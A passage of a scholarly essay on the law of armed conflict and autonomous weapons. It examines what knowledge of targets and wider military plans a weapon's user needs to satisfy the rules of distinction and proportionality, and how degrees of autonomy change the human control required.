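Heller's other line of attack concerns the third step. Critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and he argues that psychology has shown that no such soldier exists. He collects a large body of research:

- American military cadets had to decide quickly whether men were holding guns or ordinary objects. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
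- In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- Police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. When the officers were anxious, their error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20%.
- Operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged the same information about an aircraft differently depending on the order in which it arrived.

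Heller adds that training does little to remove such biases and that a person supervising a weapon would have most of them too. He therefore rejects meaningful human control as a remedy and expects machines to comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

This evidence undermines the idea that a human who decides at the last second will decide well, but two of Heller's worst cases suggest that people still need to know about the conflict. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of civilians. They had assumed it was a Taliban base and took its arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, but arches are common in that region. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of that make in that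 place and disregarded contrary signs, such as the presence of an American nutrition charity there.

Heller rightly presents both as cases of bias, but in each case the people involved also lacked or ignored a fact about the place. An autonomous weapon with that arch in its target profile would have made the same mistake, and could have repeated it at every similar building in the province.

Even Heller's account of how these weapons work supports the third step. He insists that an autonomous weapon decides nothing, because it only carries out targeting rules that people have given it, so the decision to kill belongs to whoever chose the kinds of people and objects it would target. Those people can hardly choose lawfully without knowing whether those kinds of people and objects are lawful targets in this war. Heller and the ICRC disagree about whether a person must also judge at the moment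 of the strike.

Wood agrees that the responsibility lies with people, and imagines a commander who can destroy an enemy headquarters in a city with a bomb or send in a small armed drone. The drone reliably recognises uniforms but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Between five and ten civilians work in the building. The drone would probably shoot three to five of them, while the bomb would kill them all. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the commander would be obliged to choose the drone. Many lawyers would object that the drone aims at the civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. But even to reach Wood's conclusion, the commander has to know who works in the building, what they carry and when the office block next door is full.

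### Where machines may distinguish better

Whether machines or soldiers are better at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is an empirical question, and Trabucco and Heller (2022) complain in *Beyond the Ban* that nobody had systematically compared them. They outline a method that breaks each legal rule into mental tasks and measures how well people and machines perform each one, now and as the technology improves. They also work through two scenarios.

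The first is a civilian truck loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is for civilian construction.

The second is based on a real event in Afghanistan. American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. The soldiers took them for men because they wore no headscarves, mistook their sickles for guns and opened fire. They were women and girls, who were using their headscarves to carry the grass. One died and four were injured, all aged six to seventeen.

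Trabucco and Heller give good reasons to think that a machine might have done better there. It would not have been tired, afraid or expecting to see the enemy. People holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Soldiers under fire are also bad at recognising vehicles. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces themselves destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and fighting vehicles they lost. Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy, but it does so at doorways and turnstiles, where conditions are unlike those on a battlefield. They admitted in 2022 that machines still lagged behind people in judgement. AI has improved a great deal since, which makes their forecast more plausible, at least for recognition.

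Accurate recognition would help more in the sickle scenario than in the truck scenario. A weapon that correctly identified the sickles would have held fire without knowing anything about local life. A soldier who knew that women there carry grass in their headscarves would also have held fire. With the truck, better vision would let an attacker complete the first three tasks but not reliably the fourth, because even a perfect view of the cement would not show whether it was for a clinic or a bunker. Machines are therefore most likely to judge a target correctly when its status is visible, and least likely when its status depends on purpose or use.

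For the difficult cases, Trabucco and Heller would let the weapon attack only categories that are unquestionably targetable. They oppose a ban, but this remedy is close to the ICRC's proposal. The main difference is probably over uniformed soldiers, whom the ICRC would exclude as targets.

### The freedom to hold fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to leaving targeting decisions to machines, even supposing that machines will follow the law better than people. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but does not oblige them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could lawfully have shot a man who was running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers, but he chose not to. An autonomous weapon would apply force whenever its rules allowed, so Shany and Shereshevsky want a person who can intervene in the actual targeting decision.

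This is a moral argument for having a person present at the strike, but it does not show that the user needs to know the conflict beforehand. It would also count against artillery, since a crew firing over a hill could not have spared Orwell's man either. But it does suggest that some facts are worth knowing even if they don't change a target's legal status. For example, conscripts who plan to desert remain lawful targets until they show it, but a commander who learned of their plan might delay the attack.

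### Finding out what is feasible

The argument from distinction withstands these objections if its fourth step is weakened. The law requires feasible precautions and judges people by the information reasonably available, so it cannot require anyone to know every relevant fact. It requires people to do what they practically can to find out whether the things that match the target profile in that place and time will be lawful targets. This duty applies even if people do not see better or stay calmer than machines.

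How much the user must know depends heavily on the weapon's target profile. The crew of a warship whose gun fires only at incoming missiles needs to know little about the war on land. A user who wants to use an autonomous weapon against vans needs to know who has been driving them this week and for what purpose. If nobody can find that out, the law presumes that the vans are civilian, and the user may not activate the weapon.

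## Why the user must know the wider plan a strike belongs to

Suppose the user learns that the people driving the vans are enemy soldiers moving ammunition. The vans are then lawful targets, but attacking them may still be unlawful if too many civilians would die. That limit depends on what destroying the vans would achieve, which a sensor cannot detect by observing them.

### The proportionality rule

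The proportionality rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I states the rule as a prohibition, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) makes it a duty of the people who plan or decide on an attack. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but the rule binds it too. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that state practice has made the rule customary law, in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

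Expected harm includes indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its power. The ICRC counts any such harm that the attacker could reasonably foresee, however far away or late it occurs. Armed forces have methods for estimating at least the immediate harm. American planners consider the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. They see no reason why a machine could not make the same estimate. But they point out that the estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack. That officer must still judge whether the harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, which the estimate does not cover.

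The Protocol does not define military advantage. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, which reports on a meeting of legal experts, collects the main interpretations. A 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits it to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. A later manual on air and missile warfare includes anything that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's. Lawyers generally exclude purely political or economic gains and damage to civilian morale. According to the commentary, "concrete and direct" means that the gain must be substantial and relatively close. In one war crimes trial, prosecutors argued that a target's value also depends on how likely the attack is to destroy it.

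There is no formula for deciding when civilian harm is "excessive". Civilian deaths and military gains have no common unit, and Schmitt and Thurnher stress that the test is not a comparison of dead civilians with dead soldiers. In general, the law allows more civilian harm when the attacker can reasonably expect a greater military advantage. According to the 1987 commentary, the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate.

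### One bridge and four deaths

If a family of four lives in a house beneath a road bridge, any strike that brings down the bridge will probably kill all four.

On Monday, a convoy of 12 supply trucks is due to cross the bridge. Losing it would delay the trucks by three hours, since they could use a ford upstream, and no battle depends on what they carry. On Thursday, an enemy brigade of 3,000 soldiers is retreating towards the bridge. The attacker's troops now hold the ford, and two more divisions will reach the river at dawn, so losing the bridge would trap the brigade.

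Killing four civilians looks excessive if destroying the bridge only causes a three-hour delay, but almost certainly not if it traps 3,000 soldiers. Yet a camera above the river would show the same bridge and house on both days, and perhaps the same trucks. If the attacker's own tanks needed the bridge on Friday, destroying it would be a military loss, and even one civilian death would be excessive.

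The odds of success also change the answer. If the weapon has only a one-in-ten chance of bringing down the bridge on Thursday, the expected advantage is far smaller, but the family may well die whether or not the bridge falls.

A target's value varies even when, unlike a bridge, it is military by nature. Schmitt and Thurnher compare two attacks on the same command post, each expected to kill five civilians. The attack yields more military advantage early in the war than when the enemy is already in disarray and close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is also worth more than destroying one far from the front. A user who restricts a weapon to tanks, as the ICRC recommends, has therefore dealt with much of the problem of distinction but still doesn't know how much civilian harm destroying each tank would justify.

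### A feint

The value of a strike made as a feint depends entirely on the wider plan. Suppose an army intends to land in the north but wants the enemy to expect a landing in the south. It sends autonomous weapons against radars on the southern coast, beside a fishing village where its planners expect two civilian deaths. Because no troops will land there, the strikes help only if they persuade the enemy to send its reserves south.

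A user who doesn't know about the deception could undervalue or overvalue these strikes. A user who hasn't heard of a southern landing would see little point in them, while one who believes the landing is real would think they protect thousands of soldiers on the beach.

It is debatable whether the gain from a feint counts as a "direct" military advantage. The American law-of-war manual lists diverting the enemy's resources and attention among the legitimate goals of an attack. But some commentators take "direct" to mean "without intervening condition or agency", and a feint works only if an enemy commander falls for it. The narrow reading in the 1987 commentary also seems to exclude such gains. The American view is more convincing, since most military gains depend partly on how the enemy reacts. Still, the attacker should discount the advantage by the chance that the enemy is not fooled,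 and only the people who planned the deception are likely to have a good estimate of that chance.

### The attack "as a whole"

If the wider plan counts towards a strike's military advantage, lawyers have to decide how much of the plan to include. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that the relevant advantage comes from the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The American manual's position is similar.

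There is a good case for judging a strike as part of the wider plan it belongs to. Suppose an enemy brigade can be trapped only by destroying all three bridges over a river, and four people live beneath each bridge. Destroying one bridge alone achieves nothing, because the brigade can use the others. If the commander had to judge each strike in isolation, the proportionality rule would forbid all three, even if trapping the brigade would justify twelve deaths.

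But judging each strike by the wider plan makes it easy to count the same gain several times. A commander might weigh the value of trapping the whole brigade against the four civilian deaths at the first bridge, and then do the same at the second and third. Twenty such strikes could each pass that test and together kill eighty people. To avoid this, the commander has to add up the civilian harm over the same set of strikes as the advantage.

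The ICRC accepts that an attacker may judge concerted strikes in light of the attack as a whole, but insists that this attack must be "a finite event with defined limits", citing the International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017). In the ICRC's view, the strikes must be related, for example because together they are meant to destroy one composite objective. In its example, loitering munitions are sent against enemy radars as part of a complex air attack on an air-defence system, and the user may judge each radar's destruction by what it contributes to that attack.

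Strikes by the same weapon can be unrelated. If a loitering munition spends six hours searching a valley for armoured vehicles, the vehicles it finds may have no connection to one another. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack and wants the user to weigh each one separately unless a common plan connects them.

The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage the attacker expects. The Protocol's rule contains neither "clearly" nor "overall", and supporters of a wide frame can point to the Statute's use of "overall". However, the Statute defines when a person is criminally liable, and a commander who escapes conviction under it may still have broken the Protocol's rule. The Statute also keeps the Protocol's words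 "concrete and direct", so "overall" can hardly include every remote benefit.

The whole war is too wide a frame for judging military advantage, though strategic effects may occasionally be concrete enough to count. An attacker who weighed civilian deaths against victory could justify almost any number of them, and what an attack on one bridge contributes to victory is usually too speculative to be concrete or direct. Several authorities cited in the ICRC's meeting report exclude the larger political context of the war, and one says that even forcing the enemy to negotiate is not a military advantage under this rule. An American government report on the 1991 Gulf War, however, linked military advantage more broadly to "the full context of a war strategy".

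The choice of frame changes what the user has to find out:

| Frame | Advantage that counts | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| The single strike | What the enemy loses with this target | The target's present role and the fighting around it |
| The attack as a whole | The strike's contribution to a limited operation | The operation's aim and end, the other strikes it depends on, and the civilian harm expected from all of them |
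| The whole war | The strike's contribution to victory | The national strategy, though this frame is too wide for the rule |

A commander who relies on the second frame can count more advantage but also has to know more. At the three bridges, that includes whether the other two strikes are still going ahead, because if another unit has cancelled one of them, the remaining strikes no longer trap anybody.

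Since the ICRC requires every strike that an autonomous weapon might make to be lawful, the user has to consider the worst case, in which the least valuable target that fits the profile appears where the most civilians are. If the weapon might find either a tank attacking friendly troops or a broken-down tank beside a school, a strike on either one must be lawful.

### Choosing between targets

When an attacker could gain a similar military advantage from several objectives, Article 57(3) requires it to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an army that wants to disrupt the enemy's command and control temporarily by cutting its electricity. The army may not send an autonomous weapon against substations if it could feasibly achieve the same disruption by attacking transmission lines, with fewer civilians at risk.

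To make that choice, somebody has to know what the power cut is for. If the army needs a few hours of confusion during its own advance, cutting the lines may be enough. If it needs the power off for months, cutting a line that engineers can repair in a day does not give a similar advantage. Similarly, a user ordered to "destroy the bridge" may never consider blocking an empty stretch of road beyond it, which would delay Monday's convoy just as long and kill nobody.

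A weapon whose profile contains only substations cannot make the comparison, so a person has to make it before activation. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Brigham Young University law professor Jensen (2020) accepts that this choice inherently requires judgement, but thinks future weapons may be able to exercise it. Until then, he expects machines to help, because they can stay over an area and gather information for longer than people can.

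### Calling off the attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be called off if it turns out to be aimed at a civilian target or likely to cause excessive harm. An attack can also become disproportionate because its military value has fallen, though people usually imagine a change on the civilian side, such as a school bus arriving. If the retreating brigade gets across the river at 3 a.m., the family is in no more danger than before, but the reason for accepting their deaths is gone.

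A user who knows only the target would have no reason to intervene at that point. The ICRC says that instructions issued in advance cannot be sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues. It wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate autonomous weapons in time.

The objection that nobody can recall a shell is weak for weapons that loiter, because a shell lands within seconds or minutes, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours. Jensen takes the duty to run until launch, and quotes Horowitz and Scharre's observation that people have been unable to recall what they launch since they first threw rocks in anger. But he also says that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on outside evidence or evidence the weapon gathers itself.

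An attack should also stop once its purpose has been met. This follows from the proportionality rule, though it has no separate article of its own. Schmitt and Thurnher note that a strike is unlawful if it harms civilians and offers no military advantage. If the brigade surrenders at noon while a weapon is still circling over the road in search of trucks, some of the trucks may still match its target profile, but destroying them may no longer offer any military advantage.

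The ICRC proposes that weapons which users cannot monitor and switch off should disable themselves when they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for. A timer can only approximate this, because it is set for when the user expects the purpose to be met. Schmitt and Thurnher cite a requirement in the Pentagon's 2012 directive that weapons complete engagements within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, or stop or seek further instructions. Setting that time also requires knowing the wider plan.

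### What a reasonable commander would know

The law does not require perfect knowledge of any of this. The leading statement of the standard comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. According to the summary of *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the test is what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" would have expected. This person makes reasonable use of the information the attacker had. Military lawyers often call this person the reasonable commander.

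The tribunal judged attacks by the harm expected, not the harm that resulted. In one shelling incident, half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack, when planned, had clearly been expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The same principle also protects attackers, such as one in Schmitt and Thurnher's example who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. If five would not have been excessive, the attacker has not broken the rule.

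Twelve states made a similar point when they ratified the Protocol. Australia declared that commanders have to decide using the information they have from all sources at the time. Germany added that nobody should judge those decisions with hindsight.

These statements limit what a user must know, but they do not excuse a user who never asks. According to the ICRC, attackers must keep gathering information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A commander with a working line to headquarters should ask whether friendly troops still hold the ford before activating a weapon against the bridge. A platoon leader under fire with a broken radio may have to act on the last report. Courts may be slow to second-guess how a commander weighed four deaths against a trapped brigade, but they can more easily establish whether the commander had any reason to think the brigade would be trapped.

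### Plans that operators may not see

Armies have good reasons to keep plans from the people who carry them out. The enemy may capture operators or intercept their messages, and a feint fails if the enemy learns that it is one.

Jensen shows that attackers often act without the full picture. He cites a cyber warfare manual, which states that the person who executes an attack might not know the target's character or even its identity, and need only verify what is feasible in the circumstances. In an example he takes from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, bad weather prevents an F-16 pilot from seeing the target. The pilot has been briefed on it, but relies on superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and does no legal analysis during the mission. When states negotiated the Protocol, several delegations worried that the words "those who plan or decide" would burden junior officers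 with judgements that belonged to their superiors.

The objection shows that not every operator needs to know the entire plan, but it does not show that an attack can be lawful when nobody who decides on it knows its purpose. How far a commander's knowledge can substitute for the operator's is a separate question. The comparison with the pilot is also imperfect, because the pilot's superiors had examined one particular target. When someone activates an autonomous weapon, their superiors have not done this, so their instructions have to cover whatever the weapon might find.

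Operators can often do without the plan if they know its purpose, which they can learn from the statement of intent that mission command relies on. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the American definition of commander's intent as "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation". At the bridge, the order might be to keep enemy vehicles from crossing until 6 a.m., to accept no more than four civilian deaths, and to stop and call headquarters if the enemy retakes the ford. An operator could follow this order without knowing that two divisions were on their way.

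The order for the feint could give a harm limit and an end time without revealing the deception. The operator could not then notice that the enemy's reserves had already moved, so headquarters would have to watch for that and call off the weapon. A false explanation would be more dangerous than none, because an operator who believed in the southern landing might keep the weapon flying to protect troops who were never coming.

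### Values set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher offer a way for people to judge military advantage before they know the target. A person would decide how much civilian harm a type of target could justify, and the weapon would hold fire whenever its estimate of the harm exceeded that limit. The limit might be one civilian death for an enemy tank, which they consider generally reasonable in high-intensity fighting. If destroying the tank would not justify even one civilian death at that stage of the war, the commander would not use the weapon.

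Because advantage depends so much on context, they say the limit must be either very conservative or adjustable. Operators could adjust it before launch or by radio during the mission. Later weapons might adjust it themselves within rules that people had set. For example, a weapon might accept more harm if it found a concentration of tanks, which poses a greater threat than one tank, or a tank heading towards the front.

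The scheme is a serious answer to the claim that machines cannot apply the proportionality rule, because the law requires a reasonable judgement, not an exact one, and soldiers also make rough estimates in battle. But people still need to know just as much about the plan, since whoever sets the limit must know what a tank is worth in this operation. Schmitt and Thurnher also say that the commander who orders the weapon into battle must understand the values embedded in it and judge whether they suit the circumstances. They conclude that people will continue to make the actual proportionality decision for the immediate future.

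Jensen goes further, arguing that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, so a machine may do it if it can do it well enough. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identify this as a basic disagreement over whether IHL regulates only the effects of attacks or also requires people to make certain judgements. Even if Jensen is right, a machine skilled at analysis would still not know that a second bridge had to fall by dawn unless somebody told it or gave it access to the plan. Current AI models might make good use of such information, but an army unwilling to trust an operator with its plans might be just as unwilling to load them into a drone that could crash behind enemy lines.

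Settings made in advance also go out of date, some faster than others. A warhead's blast radius stays the same for the whole mission, but the number of people in a market changes over the day, and the value of a target can change in a moment, as it does when the last vehicle of the brigade crosses the bridge. If the user allowed four deaths at 2 a.m. and the brigade was across by 3, the setting was wrong by then. According to a description Jensen cites, the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. A battle can go through several phases in that time.

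How long a setting remains valid therefore varies. A sensible user would identify the next event that could change the target's value, and have the setting expire before then unless somebody renews it. Renewal by radio would solve much of the problem, but it is impossible when the link fails, and Schmitt and Thurnher themselves argue that armies will want autonomous weapons partly because the enemy can jam their links.

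The very conservative setting stays proportionate longest as the plan changes. If a weapon strikes only when no civilian harm is expected, there is nothing for the military advantage to outweigh, so a change of plan cannot make the strike disproportionate. The estimate of harm must still be right, and the target must still be a military objective. The military disadvantage may be large, since the brigade could escape while the family was at home. But where there are no civilians to harm, the user needs to know much less about the plan. The crew that laid a CAPTOR mine in deep water could comply with the proportionality rule while knowing very little about the naval campaign.

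## How a weapon's autonomy changes the involvement required

As a weapon becomes more autonomous, its user has to judge more possible strikes, and has to do so before activating it rather than at the moment of the strike. A drone pilot who fires at a truck has to judge one strike, and can look at the truck while doing so. Someone who sends a loitering munition to search the same road has to judge every strike it might make before any truck has come into view.

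*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this change as a growing distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. The gap in understanding, which it calls "cognitive distancing", does not depend on how far away the person is. A pilot on another continent may know exactly which truck a missile will hit, while a soldier who buried a mine a hundred metres away does not know who will set it off.

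Judging earlier has some advantages. Before activation, the user may have several hours, good maps and a lawyer to consult, whereas the pilot may have only seconds. But the user has to rely on a forecast, and forecasts become less reliable as they cover a larger area and a longer period.

### Seven variables

Two weapons can both select their own targets and still require very different amounts of thought. The difference comes from several variables:

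| Variable | Less demanding | More demanding | What the user must do in the more demanding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | The user picks one ship | The weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile | Judge a whole type of target in advance |
| Breadth of the target profile | Incoming missiles | Any truck | Find out what else in the area would match |
| Area | The sky around a ship | A valley with villages | Know who and what is in every part of it |
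| Duration | Seconds | Days | Foresee how the area will change |
| Number of strikes | One | Dozens | Add up the harm, and allow for one error recurring |
| Ability to adapt | Fixed rules | Learning after activation | Predict how the weapon's behaviour might change |
| Time to intervene | Minutes | None | Do all the checking beforehand |

Each of these variables can increase the effect of the others. A weapon with a broad target profile does little harm if it is active for ten seconds over an empty sea, but over a town its user would have to consider thousands of vehicles.

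States have already set a legal limit on the number of strikes for one kind of weapon. The ICRC notes that the Convention on Cluster Munitions bans bombs that scatter explosive submunitions, but exempts those with fewer than ten if each submunition is designed to find and engage a single target object and can disable itself. The CBU-105 has 40 submunitions, too many for the exemption.

If a weapon adapts, more thought by its user may stop helping beyond some point. Boulanin and colleagues note that the effects of even fixed rules are hard to predict, because they depend on what the weapon encounters. If the weapon keeps learning after activation, the user may not know the rules either. The ICRC concludes that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful however carefully the user prepared. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander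 could predict only as a set of probabilities.

The user of any autonomous weapon also needs to understand its sensors. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs. A user who does not know whether a bomb steers by GPS or laser cannot tell whether false GPS signals or a smokescreen will send it astray. Likewise, the user of an autonomous weapon has to know how well it recognises targets at night, in bad weather and when the enemy sets out decoys.

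### Four weapons compared

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone chooses the target, watches it and fires. Most of the pilot's mental involvement comes just before the strike. Planning can leave some questions open, such as whether anyone else is on the road, because the pilot can look again before firing.

With a homing missile, the operator has to make the judgement slightly earlier. The operator picks a tank, the missile locks on to it, and at launch the operator has to be satisfied that the tank will still be a lawful target when the missile arrives. Some missiles can be fired together at a line of tanks and coordinate so that no two hit the same one. The operator doesn't know which missile will hit which tank, but has identified all of them.

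The British missile Brimstone shows how a small change in autonomy can make the operator's task much harder. In one mode, the operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile searches it for targets. The missile cannot loiter, so an operator who is not confident that the box contains targets will probably waste it. Because the operator no longer chooses each vehicle, they must also know what else is in the box. An early version had only this autonomous mode. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in the Afghanistan campaign, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for laser guidance that would let a person select the target.

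A supervised defensive gun, such as the American Phalanx, selects and fires at incoming missiles on its own because a person could not react in time. The user makes most of the judgements beforehand, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and checking which aircraft might pass. An operator then watches and can stop the gun, but may have only seconds to do so.

Suppose a loitering munition spends six hours searching a valley for military trucks. Its user has to consider civilian trucks, the villages beside the road, the weather and any change in the fighting during those six hours. If an operator watches through the munition's camera and can stop it, some of these judgments can wait until a truck appears. If nobody watches, the user has to make all of them before activating the munition.

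The gun and the munition both select their targets, but the gun's user has far less to think through, because few things look like a missile diving at a ship and the right response hardly varies. How much a user must think therefore depends more on how many different situations could lead to a strike than on how many steps the machine performs.

### Sharkey's levels and a graded scheme

Sharkey ranks human control over weapons in five levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the campaign group that Sharkey chairs, adopt his levels with changes to the last two. In their version:

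1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, but a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, and nobody is involved after activation.

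Only weapons at levels 4 and 5 are autonomous weapons. The levels describe who acts and when, but not how large the area is or what the weapon might hit, so a mine in deep water and an unsupervised munition over a crowded city are both at level 5.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a set of "if-then" rules rather than a single formula for all weapons. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control required. They reject a single formula because a strict one would outlaw defensive guns that few people object to, while a lax one would leave a weapon unrestrained once it is deployed. Their example of a lax formula is the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack.

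By default, a person must choose every target, as at levels 1 and 2. States could agree on exceptions:

- **Targets chosen in advance:** level 3 is enough if planners have already selected and located the target. The operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- **Places without civilians:** level 3 is also enough on the high seas or in a desert. If the targets are people or crewed vehicles, a person must still check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering.
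- **Defence against shells and missiles:** level 4 may be acceptable for weapons such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome.

Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they are always a reason to use level 1 or 2. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the area and time are so tightly limited that every targeting decision can be traced to the operator.

Under these rules, armies could keep the piloted drone, the homing missile and the defensive gun. They could use the loitering munition only if a person chose each target, and it would then no longer be an autonomous weapon. Brimstone's kill box is a borderline case, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for it.

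Amoroso and Tamburrini's basic idea is sound, since the control a weapon needs depends on the weapon and its use. Their ban on level 5 is harder to justify on safety grounds. The CAPTOR mine lay unsupervised in deep water, probably for far too long to qualify for their exception, yet CNAS judged its risk to be very low. The ban makes more sense as a moral rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent unlawful strikes and keep somebody accountable, but also to ensure that a moral agent makes any decision that affects people's lives. When the mine attacks a submarine, nobody has decided to kill that particular crew. Readers who think the decision to lay the mine is enough will find the rule too strict.

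### Every possible strike

To meet the ICRC's demand that users judge every possible strike in advance, the user of the munition over the valley would have to work through several questions:

1. What in the valley could match the target profile?
2. Which of those things would be lawful targets?
3. Who might be near each of them?
4. How could the answers change before the munition's last hour?

Nobody could list every combination of truck, place and minute. The ICRC says the assessment is possible only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings reduce the number of potential outcomes. Requiring users to think through all the situations that might lead to a strike therefore also limits how they may use the weapon. If they cannot do so, they have to narrow the target profile, shrink the area or shorten the time until they can.

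The ICRC limits this demand to changes that users could reasonably foresee. Its proposed treaty rule on unpredictable effects requires a user to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate, and Boulanin and colleagues similarly speak of "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects. On this reading, users may assess kinds of strikes, such as those on a parked truck or on a truck in a village street, without picturing each one. Taken literally, the demand would rule out almost any weapon, since pilots and gunners also hit things they did not foresee.

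The standard is still demanding. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against enemy troop carriers if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

### How many wrong strikes to expect

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the user of a searching weapon has to estimate. Suppose an army sends a group of loitering munitions to search 40 square kilometres for military trucks for six hours. Each hour, one similar-looking civilian truck comes into view for every two square kilometres. The munitions mistake 2% of these civilian trucks for military ones, and they carry enough warheads to strike every truck they identify as military.

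Expected wrong strikes = area × similar civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × hours × false-match rate

= 40 × 0.5 × 6 × 0.02 = 2.4

The munitions would see 120 similar civilian trucks and strike two or three of them. Halving the area or the duration halves the expected number of wrong strikes, and halving both cuts it to a quarter:

| Search | Similar civilian trucks seen | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one |
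|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km² for 6 hours | 120 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 20 km² for 6 hours | 60 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 40 km² for 3 hours | 60 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 20 km² for 3 hours | 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 20 km² for 3 hours at night, with a fifth of the traffic | 6 | 0.12 | 11% |

The last row shows that the user's choice of hours also matters. A user who knows when local people drive can reduce the danger far more than one who only sets a shorter timer. Knowledge can also let the user shrink the search area. An army that doesn't know where the enemy trucks are risks missing them if it halves the area, but one with a recent sighting may lose nothing.

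Halving the weapon's false-match rate would also reduce the expected number of wrong strikes by as much as halving the search area. But if commanders respond to the improvement by searching twice the area, the expected number stays the same.

The calculation assumes steady traffic, although an evacuation could multiply the traffic by ten within an hour. The chances in the last column also assume that the mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose the 2% arises because the munitions always misidentify one model of truck, and a farming cooperative owns all the trucks of that model. The munitions might hit nothing on most days, but could hit the cooperative's whole convoy on the day of the harvest.

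The expected number of wrong strikes also cannot be weighed against military advantage in the ordinary way, because the proportionality rule concerns civilians harmed in attacks on military targets, and here the weapon would be aiming at the civilian trucks themselves. By the ICRC's standard, even the search with 0.6 expected wrong strikes looks unlawful, because the user could reasonably expect civilian trucks to trigger the weapon. Wood's comparison between a bomb and an imperfect drone suggests instead that the law should permit some errors if every alternative would kill more civilians. Under either view, a user who has never made such an estimate has little basis for judging the attack.

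### Three means of control

Boulanin and colleagues sort the ways of limiting these risks into three groups. Users can control the weapon's parameters by restricting its targets, area, duration and effects, or by making it switch itself off. They can control the environment by using the weapon where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out. They can also control the weapon through human–machine interaction, by watching it and intervening when necessary.

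Armies have long combined these methods. In 1907, states agreed to a limit on the weapon itself, requiring naval contact mines to become harmless when their users lose control of them. Air-defence crews radio civilian aircraft and ships to stay out of the area while an automatic mode is on. Robotic sentry guns detect and track intruders, but a person currently decides whether to fire.

More control of one kind can partly make up for less of another. Plans quickly go out of date in a city, so Boulanin and colleagues would compensate with tight limits on time and area and with live supervision. In the calculation above, a smaller area, a roadblock that turns back half the civilian trucks, and an operator who catches half the false matches would each halve the expected number of wrong strikes.

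But safeguards with equal effects in a formula can differ in important ways. A roadblock still works when the radio link fails, whereas an operator can no longer intervene. People are also poor at supervising machines for long periods. Keeping civilians away does not protect a wounded enemy soldier, so a weapon that attacks people needs some way to spare those who are out of the fight, even in a desert with no civilians.

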